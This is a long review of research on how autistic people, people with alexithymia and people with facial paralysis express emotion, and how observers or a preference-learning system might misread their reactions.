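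In the photograph experiment, autistic observers had no reliable advantage with autistic faces, which Brewer and colleagues took as evidence of individual styles. The few autistic observers who came across pictures of themselves recognised 63% of their own expressions but only 50% of other autistic people's, which suggests that a face can carry information that strangers miss. This isn't specific to autism, since the four non-autistic people who saw themselves had a larger advantage (81% against 56%), although it fell just short of significance. People in either group might also have done better with their own pictures because they remembered posing for them.

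The motion-capture study partly supports both possibilities. The groups differed on average, for example in the weaker smile, as would be expected from a shared tendency. But the autistic participants also varied more from one another than the non-autistic participants. Brewer and colleagues also mention that there may be subgroups of autistic people with a common style, which their sample was too small to reveal. Quinde-Zlibut, Munshi and colleagues (2022) explored a similar idea in *Identifying and describing subtypes of spontaneous empathic facial expression production*, using automated face coding to look for different profiles of expressiveness among autistic adults.

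Autistic people could also share a style of facial expression without it helping them read one another. Keating and colleagues asked participants to judge emotions from moving dots that traced actors' faces. Among non-autistic participants, those who moved their own faces more consistently were more accurate, and consistency accounted for 42% of the variation in accuracy. Among autistic participants, no measure of their own expressions predicted accuracy. Perhaps non-autistic people read a face partly by comparing it with what their own would do, and autistic people rely on this less. If so, a shared style wouldn't help autistic people much in reading one another. The evidence for this is only a correlation in two groups of about 25 people each.

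### The case for the double empathy problem

Damian Milton proposed the double empathy problem in 2012, and autistic scholars did much of the work of developing it. *The social self* quotes him defining it as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". On this view, misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people are failures on both sides. *In defense of the double empathy problem hypothesis* traces the mismatch to differences in how people express themselves and perceive the world, which correspond roughly to display and appraisal.

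For decades, psychologists tested whether autistic people could read others by showing them material that non-autistic people had made. *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* gives the example of animated triangles, where the "correct" answer was the one that the non-autistic designers had intended. Autistic people did worse, and researchers attributed this to a deficit in understanding minds. But a test that uses material from only one group can't distinguish a deficit from a mismatch between the groups. Non-autistic people also had trouble when researchers asked them to guess events from autistic people's reactions or interpret triangles that autistic people had moved.

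*Social motor synchrony and interactive rapport in autistic, non-autistic, and mixed-neurotype dyads* summarises earlier findings that pairs of autistic people, like pairs of non-autistic people, feel more rapport than mixed pairs do, and that outside observers see more rapport between them. *The social self* describes an experiment in which autistic people passed information to one another about as well as non-autistic people did, while mixed groups did worse.

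*Communication in Autistic Adults* reviews research on rapport and reports that more eye contact and more small signals of listening, such as nods, are associated with higher rapport in non-autistic pairs but lower rapport in autistic pairs. An observer who takes eye contact as a sign that two people are getting on would therefore tend to judge autistic pairs with higher rapport as getting on worse, and watching them more closely would make him more confident in this mistake.

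### The evidence against it

Critics complain that the theory makes few clear predictions and that people apply it to many different things. Its most testable prediction, that people read members of their own group better, has found little support. In both the photograph and the triangle experiments, autistic observers were not reliably better at reading autistic people. Both experiments were small, but larger tests have followed.

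In 2025, researchers repeated the information-passing experiment with a larger sample and found no differences between autistic, non-autistic and mixed groups. *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (2026) mentions this failed replication and reports a new test. For this test, researchers secretly filmed five pairs, each with one autistic and one non-autistic person, as they got to know each other and worked out the rules of a game. The people filmed then watched themselves and wrote down what they had been thinking. Next, 55 autistic and 51 non-autistic adults watched the films, which paused where 38 of these thoughts had occurred, and guessed each thought. Raters who didn't know the aim of the study scored how closely each guess matched the written thought.

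The autistic observers were no better at guessing autistic people's thoughts than non-autistic people's. They were less accurate overall than the non-autistic observers, and observers found autistic people harder to read. These findings count against the theory more than the photographs do, because the behaviour was unposed and the people filmed reported their own thoughts. The study's weakness as a test of a shared style is that every autistic person on film was talking to a non-autistic person and might have behaved differently with an autistic friend.

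In *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People* (Rum, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), five autistic and five non-autistic people told true stories from their lives and rated their own feelings. Then 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic adults each watched one storyteller from each group and continuously rated the storyteller's feelings. Accuracy didn't depend reliably on whether the observer or the storyteller was autistic. Autistic observers did relatively better with autistic storytellers at judging how positive or negative the feeling was, but the effect was tiny (0.13 standard deviations) and not quite significant (p = .059).

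*When We Misread Autistic People* (Steigman, 2026), which announced the study, suggests that misunderstandings may arise because autistic and non-autistic styles of communication don't naturally align. The accuracy scores only weakly support this, since observers understood autistic and non-autistic storytellers about equally well. This may be because the observers could hear the words, whereas a preference learner that relies on a silent camera could not.

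Non-autistic observers in this study rated themselves considerably more empathic than autistic observers did, but they were no more accurate. People evidently don't judge well how accurately they understand somebody. This may also explain why autistic people report understanding each other better, even though most experiments don't show it. They may feel more at ease together, or less pressure to hide how they normally behave, and either would increase rapport without improving accuracy.

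There is fairly good evidence that autistic and non-autistic people often get on less well with each other. There is much less evidence that autistic people are better at working out what other autistic people feel, which is the claim that matters for reading reactions. Results so far suggest that autistic people's expressions vary from person to person, with perhaps a few common tendencies. An autistic stranger would therefore probably not be much better than a non-autistic one at interpreting an autistic person's face.

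### What posing leaves out

In the motion-capture and photograph experiments, participants made a face for an emotion a researcher named, rather than reacting to something they liked or disliked. This measures what people do when they try to look happy, but reading their values from their reactions depends on what they do when they are happy and may not be thinking about their face. Someone could pose a happy face that any stranger would recognise and still look blank on opening a present. Lampi's results are compatible with this possibility.

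Researchers disagree about whether autistic people's expressions look more or less unusual when posed than when spontaneous. Keating and colleagues suspect posing may exaggerate the difference between autistic and non-autistic people. They cite an experiment in which autistic adults' happy expressions were harder to recognise than other people's when posed, but not when the experimenters evoked the emotion. Brewer and colleagues expect larger differences in real life, because people in conversation must also follow what the other person is saying and react without being told to. Trevisan's pooled results give some support to this, but the studies of unprompted expressions ranged from small children at play to adults talking to someone they had just met.

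There is little direct evidence to settle the matter. *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments*, a systematic review, found only seven studies that used newer technology to examine autistic people's spontaneous expressions. Posing experiments also exclude people who can't follow the instructions. The autistic adults in the motion-capture study had an average IQ of 113, but the pooled studies found the largest differences among people with intellectual disability. Many of these people can't easily say what they want, so others have to rely heavily on their reactions.

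### Learned displays

Some autistic adults deliberately learn to make the expressions that other people expect. Trevisan suggests that experience helps autistic people develop such strategies. This would fit the smaller differences in older groups, although the pooled studies compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time. A learned smile can be very informative, as when a woman who knows that her pleasure doesn't show smiles on purpose so that her friend can tell she likes the scarf he gave her. But if she has learned that one smiles at presents, she will also smile at the ones she dislikes. Suppose she smiles at 90% of the presents she likes and 85% of those she doesn't, and her friend initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she likes the scarf. Her smile should raise his estimate to only about 51%. If he assumes that she smiles at just 30% of the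 presents she dislikes, he will raise it to 75%. He is then likely to keep buying her scarves, and the better she has learned to smile, the less reason he will have to suspect a mistake.

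## Autistic children playing with objects chosen to interest them

Small children have had little time to learn which expressions other people expect, so their smiles are less likely to be deliberate than an adult's. For *Positive, negative, neutral—or unknown?* (2022), Jacques, Courchesne and colleagues filmed 37 autistic and 39 typical children aged 27 to 56 months at play and timed their expressions. The researchers filled the room with things that autistic children might like, and let the people coding the videos say when they couldn't tell what an expression meant.

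### The room and the coders

The same team had developed the play session for an earlier study, *What interests young autistic children?* (Jacques, Courchesne and colleagues, 2018). They chose the objects using published research and a survey of 61 professionals who worked with young autistic children, then tried them out. The room held 34 or 40 objects, depending on the version, including books, a dictionary, magnetic letters and numbers, balloons and a bubble gun. The team removed a remote-controlled dinosaur because it frightened many children in both groups. They didn't ask autistic people what to include, and they acknowledge that doing so might have produced a different list.

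Each session lasted about half an hour. For the first five minutes, the child played freely while a researcher sat in a corner. For the next five, the researcher copied the child or activated whatever the child was exploring. In the third and longest part, called semi-structured play, the researcher took 11 more objects out of a box one at a time, demonstrated each and let the child have it for up to two minutes. The session ended with another five minutes of free play. Nobody tried to stop the children from flapping their hands or making other unusual movements unless a child might get hurt.

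Two undergraduates with no special knowledge of autism coded the videos without knowing the children's diagnoses or the study's purpose. They marked a face as neutral unless they saw something else. A smile counted as positive, whether or not the teeth showed. Frowning, crying, lips pulled down or a mouth open in fear counted as negative. They used "unknown" when the child seemed to be expressing an emotion but they couldn't tell whether it was positive, negative or neutral, and a separate code when they couldn't see the face.

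| Expression | Average seconds, autistic | Average seconds, typical | Autistic children who showed it | Typical children who showed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97.8 | 142.4 | 91.9% | 97.4% |
| Negative | 6.5 | 3.4 | 37.8% | 20.5% |
| Neutral | 1,005.0 | 966.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Unknown | 14.1 | 0 | 43.2% | 0% |

Only the difference in unknown expressions was statistically significant (p < .001).

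Children in both groups had a neutral expression for nearly nine-tenths of the time that the coders could see their faces, but they don't seem to have been bored. In the 2018 study, which included these children and 16 others, both groups explored objects for an average of about 25 minutes, and each child tried around 18 of them. A child can evidently be absorbed in a toy for a long time without smiling, so an observer who waited for smiles would miss most of the interest in either group.

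### Fewer smiles when an adult chose the toy

Jacques and colleagues found no evidence that autistic children express less positive emotion in a setting that suits them, but the autistic children smiled for about 31% less time than the typical children. The p-value for this difference was .063, and the researchers required .01 because they were making several comparisons. With groups of this size, that threshold gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least roughly 0.8 standard deviations. The difference in smiling time was 0.44 standard deviations, close to Trevisan's pooled figure for frequency and duration (0.38). The results therefore don't show that the usual gap disappeared. Jacques and colleagues call for larger samples and tests of whether the groups are equivalent.

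Nearly all of the gap came from semi-structured play, where the autistic children smiled for an average of 59 seconds and the typical children for 104 (p = .025). In the two periods of free play combined, the averages were 25 and 24 seconds. When the researcher followed the child's lead, both groups averaged about 14 seconds.

If this pattern is real, autistic children smiled as much as other children when they chose what to play with, but less when an adult chose for them. That would fit the study Trevisan cites, in which autistic children showed more pleasure than other children when absorbed in their own activity. But the 11 objects in the box may have appealed less to the autistic children, or the typical children may have been smiling at the researcher rather than the toys. The coding didn't record what the children were smiling at, so the data can't separate these explanations.

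### How the choice of toys can make a child seem joyless

Kaale, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Early interaction in autism spectrum disorder*, filmed 58 autistic children aged two to four playing with their mothers for ten minutes. The toys were a standard set that included a ball, a car, a stuffed animal, blocks and toy phones. They counted signs of positive feeling during joint engagement, when mother and child are both involved with the same thing. According to Jacques and colleagues, 45% of these children showed no positive feeling during joint engagement. In the room designed for autistic children, only 8% never smiled.

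Much of this contrast probably comes from watching the children for longer. In the ten minutes of free play, 24% of the autistic children and 26% of the typical ones never smiled. The mothers' study also counted only moments of joint engagement, so a child who rarely played jointly had little opportunity to score. Neither study gave the same children both sets of toys, which would be necessary to find out how much the toys mattered.

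Still, the wrong toys could mislead an observer. Suppose a girl loves letters and doesn't care about dolls or cars. She looks blank when given the standard set because nothing in it pleases her. An observer could correctly conclude that she doesn't want the doll, but he might also wrongly conclude that she enjoys very little, and stop looking for things she likes. He would also be wrong to conclude that her pleasure doesn't show on her face, because he hasn't yet seen her pleased.

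A preference learner could make the same mistakes. It can only compare the objects she is given. If it fits its expression model to this session, it will learn how she looks when nothing good is happening.

A girl like this would not be unusual. Ostrolenk, Boisvert and Mottron (2025) report in *What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do* that over a third of autistic children have an intense or exclusive interest in letters and numbers at diagnosis. In the 2018 play study, 33% of the autistic children and 12% of the typical children explored the books, but this difference was not significant after Jacques and colleagues corrected for the number of objects compared.

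What autistic children are doing and who is with them may also affect how they react. *Autistic preschoolers’ engagement and language use* found that autistic children spent more time engaged with their caregivers during physical play than when they had toys for pretend play. The physical play always came second, so the children may just have warmed up by then. *Affect and gaze responses during an Emotion-Evoking Task in infants* describes an experiment in which autistic five-year-olds showed more fear and less positive emotion than other children during a frightening task, but only when their fathers, not their mothers, were in the room.

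### What an "unknown" label preserves

The coders marked at least one unknown expression in 16 of the 37 autistic children. These 16 showed such expressions for about 33 seconds on average, and one did so for more than two and a half minutes. That is a small part of a session, but across the whole autistic group, unknown expressions took up more than twice as much time as negative ones.

If the coders had been required to choose between positive, negative and neutral, and had called all of these expressions negative, the autistic children would have averaged 20.6 seconds of negative expression, six times the typical children's 3.4. If the coders had called them all positive, the gap in positive expression would have shrunk from 45 seconds to 31. The two student coders' guesses could therefore have given readers quite different ideas about how happy the autistic children were.

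When a coder can't read an expression, such as the smile of someone who smiles at every present, she should leave her estimate of what the child wants unchanged. If she has to pick an answer anyway, people who use her codes will treat her guess as an observation and change their own estimates. The observers in the event-guessing and photograph experiments had to pick an answer every time, so their wrong answers include both confident mistakes and guesses.

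The label also distinguishes an unreadable face from a neutral or hidden one. A better camera might help if the face is hidden, but a child whose face is visible and unreadable may be expressing something, and it is worth trying to find out what, perhaps by asking a parent. Autism CRC, an Australian research organisation, similarly recommends in a guideline that practitioners stop or adjust what they are doing, and consult the child and the parents, if they can't tell whether an autistic child is willing to go on. A program could likewise draw no conclusion from a reaction it can't interpret.

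The two coders who labelled expressions "unknown" were strangers with little knowledge of autism, and a child's mother might have recognised many of those expressions immediately. Jacques and colleagues suggest repeating the study with autistic observers and compiling a catalogue of the expressions. They also acknowledge that some may be facial movements that don't express emotion. The coders didn't know which children were autistic, but they could see the whole child, so watching a boy flap his hands may have made a coder more likely to find his face puzzling.

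The "unknown" label also covers only the expressions that coders knew they couldn't read. Smiles were positive by definition, so a child who smiled while frustrated would have counted as happy, and one who frowned in concentration over the magnetic letters would have counted as unhappy. Jacques and colleagues had no independent evidence of what the children felt, so they never established the true valence of any expression. The finding that 43.2% of the autistic children showed unknown expressions reflects how often the coders noticed that they couldn't read an expression, which may be much less often than they misread one.

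### Hand-flapping with a smile

The team also checked which expressions accompanied hand-flapping, arm movements and looking at objects from very close up. All three were more common in autistic children. In the 2018 study, 45% of the autistic children flapped their hands, compared with 5% of the typical children.

Across the three behaviours, the share of autistic children who showed the behaviour at least once with a neutral face ranged from 24% to 51%. The range was 16% to 24% for smiling and 5% to 8% for an unknown expression. None of the autistic children showed any of the three behaviours with a negative expression.

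This is some evidence against assuming that a child who flaps is distressed. It is much weaker evidence that flapping never accompanies distress, because there were few negative expressions for the flapping to coincide with. Only 14 of the 37 autistic children showed any, and the average was 6.5 seconds. Playing with objects chosen to interest them was also unlikely to distress the children.

In *'People should be allowed to do what they like'*, Kapp, Steward and colleagues (2019) asked 31 autistic adults about stimming, the name many autistic people use for repetitive movements and sounds such as flapping, rocking or humming. Several said they flapped their hands both when happy and when distressed. One said she stimmed with "just any high emotion". On this account, you can infer from someone's flapping that she feels something strongly, but not whether the feeling is good or bad.

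You may learn more from the way she flaps. Two of the adults said that they hold their arms out and their hands open when they are happy, and keep their hands lower and closer to the body when they are upset. In *Subtyping stereotypic behavior in children* (1998), Willemsen-Swinkels, Buitelaar and van Engeland watched 26 children, some with developmental disorders and some without, in a playroom with a parent and found a comparable difference. Repetitive movements during distress, elation and calm differed in form, duration and how the child's heart rate changed around the time they began. The researchers coded the children's moods from video and could have misread some, but the heart-rate differences suggest that the moods they coded were really distinct.

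Many therapies for young autistic children nevertheless aim to reduce these movements. *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis*, a guide for therapists, explains that the purpose was often to help autistic people appear more "normal" and avoid stigma, and argues that hand-flapping rarely needs to be reduced. Jacques and colleagues cite one treatment manual whose ideal room contains only a table, chairs and closed or covered storage. A therapist who follows it takes away the things the child might enjoy and, if the treatment reduces her movements, one of the ways she would show enjoyment. The therapist may then take her blank face as confirmation that she doesn't enjoy much. In the 2018 study, children who made more repetitive movements did not explore less, though the usual worry is that such movements keep children from exploring.

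Suppressing the movement can also hide distress. Most of the adults Kapp and colleagues interviewed found stimming comfortable or calming. A child who learns to keep her hands still may be just as upset, but with less relief and fewer visible signs of distress. The American Occupational Therapy Association (AOTA) warns that trying to eliminate such behaviour without understanding what it means to the person commonly leads people to hide it, with risks of depression and suicidality.

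Researchers still study ways of reducing repetitive behaviour, though some now set conditions. In *An Investigation into the Efficacy of Self-Monitoring*, Hinderliter, Bloom and colleagues (2026) taught three boys to record their own repetitive behaviour, including chair-rocking and reciting lines from television, and rewarded them for stopping. They say they would have left out any boy who didn't want to be more aware of the behaviour, even if his parents were concerned about it. They also cite a survey of 660 people, 226 of them autistic adults, who ranked reducing such behaviour very low among the goals of therapy. *Bridging the gap* describes parents of non-speaking autistic children who instead joined in with their child's tapping or swinging, which turned a solitary activity into a shared one.

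People who live with an autistic person may know what a particular movement means. One woman told Kapp and colleagues that her husband and son get upset when they see her picking at her head, because they know it means she is very stressed. If a therapist taught her to stop, they would probably worry less, even if she felt no better.

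## Alexithymia and reduced facial expression

The woman who picks at her head could tell an interviewer what the picking means, but many people with alexithymia would struggle to explain their own reactions. There is some evidence that their faces are also less expressive.

### Measuring alexithymia

The psychiatrist Peter Sifneos coined the word "alexithymia" in 1973 for patients who seemed unable to say what they felt or why, which made psychotherapy with them difficult. The 20 statements of the Toronto Alexithymia Scale cover difficulty identifying feelings, difficulty describing them, and a habit of attending to outside events rather than one's inner life. Of two people with the same total score, one may have no idea what he feels, while the other knows but can't put it into words.

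People need some awareness of their feelings to notice that they are confused about them. Someone who rarely notices their feelings may give themselves a low alexithymia score because they don't realise they are missing anything, while someone who thinks hard about their feelings may give themselves a high score because they notice every uncertainty.

Some researchers also suspect that the scale partly measures distress. Among 88 students whom Trevisan tested for his dissertation, alexithymia scores correlated with depression scores at 0.54. He reports that most theorists still consider alexithymia and depression distinct. But depression can also make a face less expressive, so studies of alexithymia and expression need to account for it.

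A second measure of alexithymia can help. In *Invisible side of emotions*, Scarpazza, Làdavas and Cattaneo screened 241 people and accepted only those who received the same classification on the Toronto scale and in a structured interview. However, an interviewer also relies largely on what people say about themselves.

Researchers often measure alexithymia in children by asking their parents. In one questionnaire, parents rate 14 statements about their child, including one about saying "I don't know" when asked why he or she is upset. Another is about whether the child's verbal and non-verbal expressions of feeling match, so the score partly reflects expression itself. Other researchers compared parents' scores on this questionnaire with scores from one that the children filled in themselves, and found that the two were unrelated in that group.

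### The alexithymia hypothesis

In 2013 the psychologists Geoffrey Bird and Richard Cook proposed that alexithymia, not autism, accounts for many of the emotional difficulties that researchers find in autistic groups. This is possible because the two often occur together.

Trevisan reviews the early support for this idea. In one experiment, autistic and non-autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia were equally good at recognising emotions in faces. In another, participants watched loved ones receive painful shocks. Their response in a brain region involved in sensing one's own body varied with alexithymia but not with autistic traits.

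If the hypothesis also holds for facial expressions, a preference learner should adjust its expression model for alexithymia, not for an autism diagnosis. Adjusting for the diagnosis would be wrong for roughly half of autistic people and would miss the larger number of non-autistic people who have alexithymia. The hypothesis doesn't explain why alexithymia is much more common among autistic people.

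### Children watching film clips

In *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production*, Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016) tested this with 17 autistic and 17 non-autistic children aged 7 to 13. Each group had 13 boys and 4 girls, and the groups had similar scores on two IQ subtests. The children watched 12 minutes of emotional clips while webcams secretly filmed them. They wore headphones and were separated by cardboard dividers, so their expressions were probably not meant for anyone else.

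Software estimated, 30 times a second, the odds that each child's face showed a given emotion. The researchers counted an emotion as present if the odds were at least 10^0.5 to 1, or about 3 to 1, and calculated the percentage of the film during which each emotion was present. They classed only joy as positive, and anger, fear, sadness, disgust, contempt and surprise as negative.

Children whose parents rated them higher on alexithymia showed less negative expression (a correlation of −0.37) and looked neutral more often (0.43). Alexithymia was not reliably linked to how much joy they showed (−0.13). The researchers then combined the measures into one score for overall expressiveness and added sets of predictors to a regression one at a time, to see how much of the variation between children each set explained beyond those already included.

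| Predictors added | Extra variation accounted for | p |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and the two IQ subtests | 7.8% | .669 |
| Autistic traits | 0.7% | .659 |
| Alexithymia | 34.6% | < .001 |

The order in which the researchers added the two predictors mattered little. When they added alexithymia before autistic traits, alexithymia accounted for 31.6% and autistic traits accounted for a further 3.7%, which was not significant.

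The group averages fit the hypothesis less well. The autistic children scored about one standard deviation higher on alexithymia, so they should have shown less negative expression. The software instead detected more of it, for 60% of the film against 48% for the other children, although this difference was not significant. The autistic children looked neutral more often (p = .024), but this difference was not significant when Trevisan compared the untransformed percentages in his dissertation (p = .135). In this sample, therefore, there was little reduction in the autistic children's expressions for alexithymia to explain.

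Trevisan also changed his mind about analysing all 34 children together. Most of the autistic children scored high on both questionnaires and most of the others scored low on both, so any difference between the groups could appear as a correlation with alexithymia. When he recalculated the correlations within each group, the link with neutral expression was no longer significant, but the link with negative expression became stronger, at −0.58 among the autistic children and −0.56 among the others. The similar results in two separate groups are encouraging, but with 17 children, a correlation of −0.58 is compatible with a true value between about −0.14 and −0.83.

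The software may also have misclassified some faces. It labeled the children's expressions negative about half the time and joyful only about a tenth of the time, which is surprising because the clips were chosen to be entertaining. Some of the "negative" expressions may have been concentration.

### Posed and spontaneous expressions

In Keating and colleagues' motion-capture study, by contrast, autistic adults still posed happiness and anger differently from non-autistic adults when the researchers held alexithymia scores constant. This counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which autism makes no difference once you account for alexithymia. It isn't conclusive, because a questionnaire measures alexithymia imperfectly. Adjusting for the score would leave some of alexithymia's effect behind, which could look like an effect of autism.

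Alexithymia had separate effects in the same recordings. When people with higher scores posed anger while speaking, they raised the corners of the mouth and the cheeks more, as in a smile. When they posed happiness, they turned the corners of the mouth down more. This made their angry and happy expressions more alike, and in an exploratory analysis alexithymia helped predict the overlap, while autistic traits did not. Overlapping expressions could be worse for a preference learner than still ones. It should learn little from a still face, but if it mistakes an angry face for a happy one, it will infer the opposite of what the person wants. Keating and colleagues didn't test whether observers make this mistake.

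The two studies could both be right if alexithymia reduces people's spontaneous expression, while autism changes the form of the expressions they make on purpose. Trevisan, Iarocci and Birmingham (2018), in *Exploring the Underlying Mechanisms of Spontaneous and Voluntary Facial Expressions*, reported this pattern among non-autistic students. Alexithymia explained an extra 24.7% of the variation in spontaneous negative expression, and autistic traits explained an extra 14.5% of the variation in how accurately students posed emotions.

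The dissertation seems to describe the same project with more students. It supports the part of this pattern about spontaneous expressions but gives little support to the part about posed ones. When 88 students posed emotions on request, those with more alexithymia, autistic traits or depression were less accurate, and Trevisan couldn't separate the three. Only autistic traits were linked to accuracy when the students could see themselves on a screen, and none were when they copied photographs.

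The studies support a link between alexithymia and less spontaneous negative expression, and between autism and differently shaped posed expressions. They don't show that each trait affects only one kind of expression, because the 2016 study used parents' ratings and children's reactions to film clips, while the motion-capture study used self-ratings and adults' posed expressions. To separate the effects, researchers would need to record the same people both posing and reacting.

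### Taking away a toy

A person's facial expression can also fail to match their behaviour. Costa, Steffgen and Samson (2017), in *Expressive Incoherence and Alexithymia in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, studied this in 37 autistic and 41 typical children aged 3 to 13. Each child chose an attractive toy and played with it for about 15 seconds. A researcher then abruptly took it away and put it behind a transparent barrier for 30 seconds. She did this three times. Observers divided the time without the toy into nine ten-second intervals and coded the child's face and behaviour in each as negative, neutral or positive.

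Hitting, crying, saying "no" and trying to get the toy back counted as negative behaviour. Helping to return the toy, asking to play longer and starting another game counted as positive. Costa and colleagues classed three combinations of behaviour and facial expression as mismatches.

| Behaviour and face | Autistic children | Typical children |
|---|---|---|
| Negative behaviour, neutral face | 13.7% | 0.4% |
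| Negative behaviour, positive face | 20.6% | 5.7% |
| Positive behaviour, negative face | 4.3% | 5.7% |

The differences in the first two rows were significant. (The percentages can't all have the same base, because the overall figure for autistic children, 18.8%, is lower than one of its parts.)

Typical children had few opportunities for these two mismatches because they behaved negatively in an average of only 0.3 of the nine intervals, compared with 2.6 for the autistic children. The coding rules also counted stimming as negative behaviour, so a boy who smiled while flapping his hands would have counted as mismatched even if he was enjoying himself. So would a girl who grinned as she reached round the barrier, though her reaching showed that she wanted the toy.

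The typical children smiled in 4.7 of the nine intervals, and the autistic children in 1.5. Perhaps the typical children took the situation as a game or were being friendly to the researcher. An observer who went by smiles alone would have concluded that the typical children didn't much mind losing their toys. The autistic children looked negative more often (1.5 intervals against 0.5), as one would expect of frustrated children.

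When Costa and colleagues adjusted for parents' ratings of their children's alexithymia, the difference in smiling during negative behaviour fell just short of significance (p = .07), but the difference in neutral faces remained. A change from just below .05 to just above it is weak evidence that alexithymia explains the smiles. The ratings may also have reflected language ability. Twenty of the autistic children had intellectual or language delays, and a child who speaks little will find it hard to say how they feel.

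In a further analysis, which is more useful for reading reactions, children with low alexithymia ratings smiled less the more often they behaved negatively. Among children with high ratings, there was no reliable relationship between the two. If this holds up in a larger sample, a smile from a child with marked alexithymia is poor evidence that he doesn't mind what has just happened.

### Does a still face mean a weak feeling?

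A man who looks blank when his team loses may not care about the result, or he may care a great deal without showing it. Researchers can try to tell which is true by measuring heart rate or skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, and by asking people how strongly they feel.

Trevisan describes two experiments of this kind with conflicting results. Roedema and Simons (1999) showed emotional slides to students, and those high in alexithymia had weaker skin-conductance and heart-rate responses and said they felt less. Luminet and colleagues (2004) showed older adults a sad film about a woman with cancer. Those higher in alexithymia also reported less emotion, but their hearts responded more strongly. Neither team found a link between alexithymia and facial muscle activity, perhaps because the slides and the film caused little facial movement in anyone. People higher in alexithymia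 may therefore report feeling little even when their bodies respond strongly.

Bodily measures also have limits. A person's heart can race from delight as well as distress, so an observer can use heart rate to judge roughly how strongly someone is reacting, but not whether they like what is happening.

Trevisan compared students' facial expressions with the feelings they reported. Thirty-nine students told one story about a bad experience and one about a good experience, and another 49 watched film clips. Students with more alexithymia showed less negative expression during the bad story (a correlation of −0.59) and the unpleasant clips (−0.47). Depression accounted for part of the link in the story task, but a correlation of −0.37 remained. Alexithymia had no reliable relationship with how strongly students said they felt. For negative feeling, the correlations were −0.28 in one task and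 0.25 in the other.

Across all the students, negative expression had almost no relationship with reported negative feeling (0.12 for the bad story and −0.10 for the clips). Poor measurement may be part of the reason. During the bad stories, the software detected positive expressions 36% of the time and negative ones only 24%. It may have mistaken speech for smiling, or the students may have smiled out of politeness or embarrassment.

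People usually copy the expressions they see very slightly, within a second and without noticing. Scarpazza and colleagues measured this with electrodes over the muscles used for frowning and smiling. Ten adults with high alexithymia and ten with low alexithymia looked at photographs of faces and judged only whether each person was male or female. The low group's frowning muscles responded to fearful faces, peaking after about 0.6 seconds, but the high group's showed no detectable response. The high group did respond to happy faces, but later than the low group. Depression is an unlikely explanation because the researchers had excluded anyone who showed signs of it. However, reacting to a stranger's photograph is different from reacting to something that happens to you. The researchers also cite another study in which people imagined emotional situations and alexithymia made no difference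 to their facial muscle activity.

Trevisan considers several reasons why alexithymia might accompany reduced facial expression. People may hold back anger and sadness to avoid conflict or to keep distressing feelings at a distance. This would explain why the link is mostly with negative expressions, although the children showed so little joy that a link with positive expressions would have been hard to detect. People may also be poor at sensing their own bodily states, which could leave them with less to express and less to report. Or reduced expression could contribute to alexithymia, if moving the face helps people notice what they feel. If people are holding back, they still have the feelings and may show them in other ways. Trevisan cites a study of psychiatric interviews in which healthy young adults with more alexithymia used their faces less but fidgeted more.

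On this evidence, a still face is not a good reason to think that someone with alexithymia feels little, but there isn't good evidence that it usually hides strong feelings either. Trevisan notes that people with marked alexithymia may show little most of the time and then have sudden outbursts. An observer could watch such a person put up with noise, delays and a change of plan without apparent distress, then see him have an outburst over a spilled drink. The observer would probably blame the drink and miss any distress the noise had caused.

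### Asking people directly

If alexithymia affects both a person's facial expressions and her answers to questions, both can be misleading at the same time, and an observer who treats them as independent evidence will be too confident.

For example, a carer thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman minds her new daily routine. He assumes that someone who minds has a 20% chance of looking blank and a 20% chance of saying "it's fine", and that someone who doesn't mind has an 80% chance of each. She looks blank and says it's fine. Treating these as independent, he calculates:

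P(doesn't mind) = (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94%

If she has alexithymia and would look blank and say "it's fine" in either case, he should have stayed at 50%. Asking her the same question every week would only make things worse.

But she may still know what she wants. Alexithymia concerns feelings, and someone who can't say whether the new routine makes her anxious, angry or sad may be quite sure she would rather have the old one back. The Toronto scale relies on people knowing their preferences, since several of its statements begin with "I prefer", including one about light entertainment and psychological dramas. The carer might do better to ask "Would you like to go back to the old routine?" than "How do you feel about the new one?" He could also let her try both and see which she chooses.

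How well this works is uncertain, because these experiments measured feelings and expressions, not whether people could report their preferences accurately. People sometimes work out what they want from how they feel, so someone who is confused about their feelings could also be confused about their preferences, or could know what they prefer but give the wrong reason for it. Some people with alexithymia mistake the bodily signs of emotion for physical symptoms. For example, a man who feels sick with anxiety at every office party may say truthfully that he doesn't want to go to the next one, but blame the food. His colleagues might then change the caterer and invite him again, even though the party would still make him anxious.

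## Facial paralysis and Moebius syndrome

When a person with alexithymia looks blank, she may feel little or may show little, and asking her doesn't always settle which. With facial paralysis, there is usually less doubt. A woman whose facial muscles don't work can't smile at a scarf she likes, but she can normally say she likes it. Researchers can therefore use paralysis to study how observers judge someone whose face doesn't show her reactions. Observers may rely on her voice and hands, or they may mistake her still face for a reaction.

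### Between the feeling and the muscle

The brain moves the face through two facial nerves, one for each side. According to *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy*, the facial nerve controls the muscles that form expressions, move the lips in speech and close the eyes. People with Moebius syndrome never had fully working facial nerves, whereas people with acquired paralysis had working ones until illness or injury damaged them. Two common causes of acquired paralysis are Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness that usually affects one side of the face, and acoustic neuroma, a benign tumour that grows near the facial nerve.

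In both cases, the damage affects people's facial expressions but not how they evaluate things. A completely still face looks the same whether the woman likes the scarf or not, so her friend should ignore it and rely on other evidence.

Suppose he starts out 50% sure that she likes the scarf, and her voice brightens for 70% of the presents she likes and 20% of those she doesn't. If it brightens now, he should move to about 78%. But suppose he also counts her blank face as evidence, wrongly assuming that she has a 20% chance of looking blank if she is pleased and an 80% chance if she isn't. He then ends up at 47%, slightly less sure than before she spoke, even though he heard her voice correctly.

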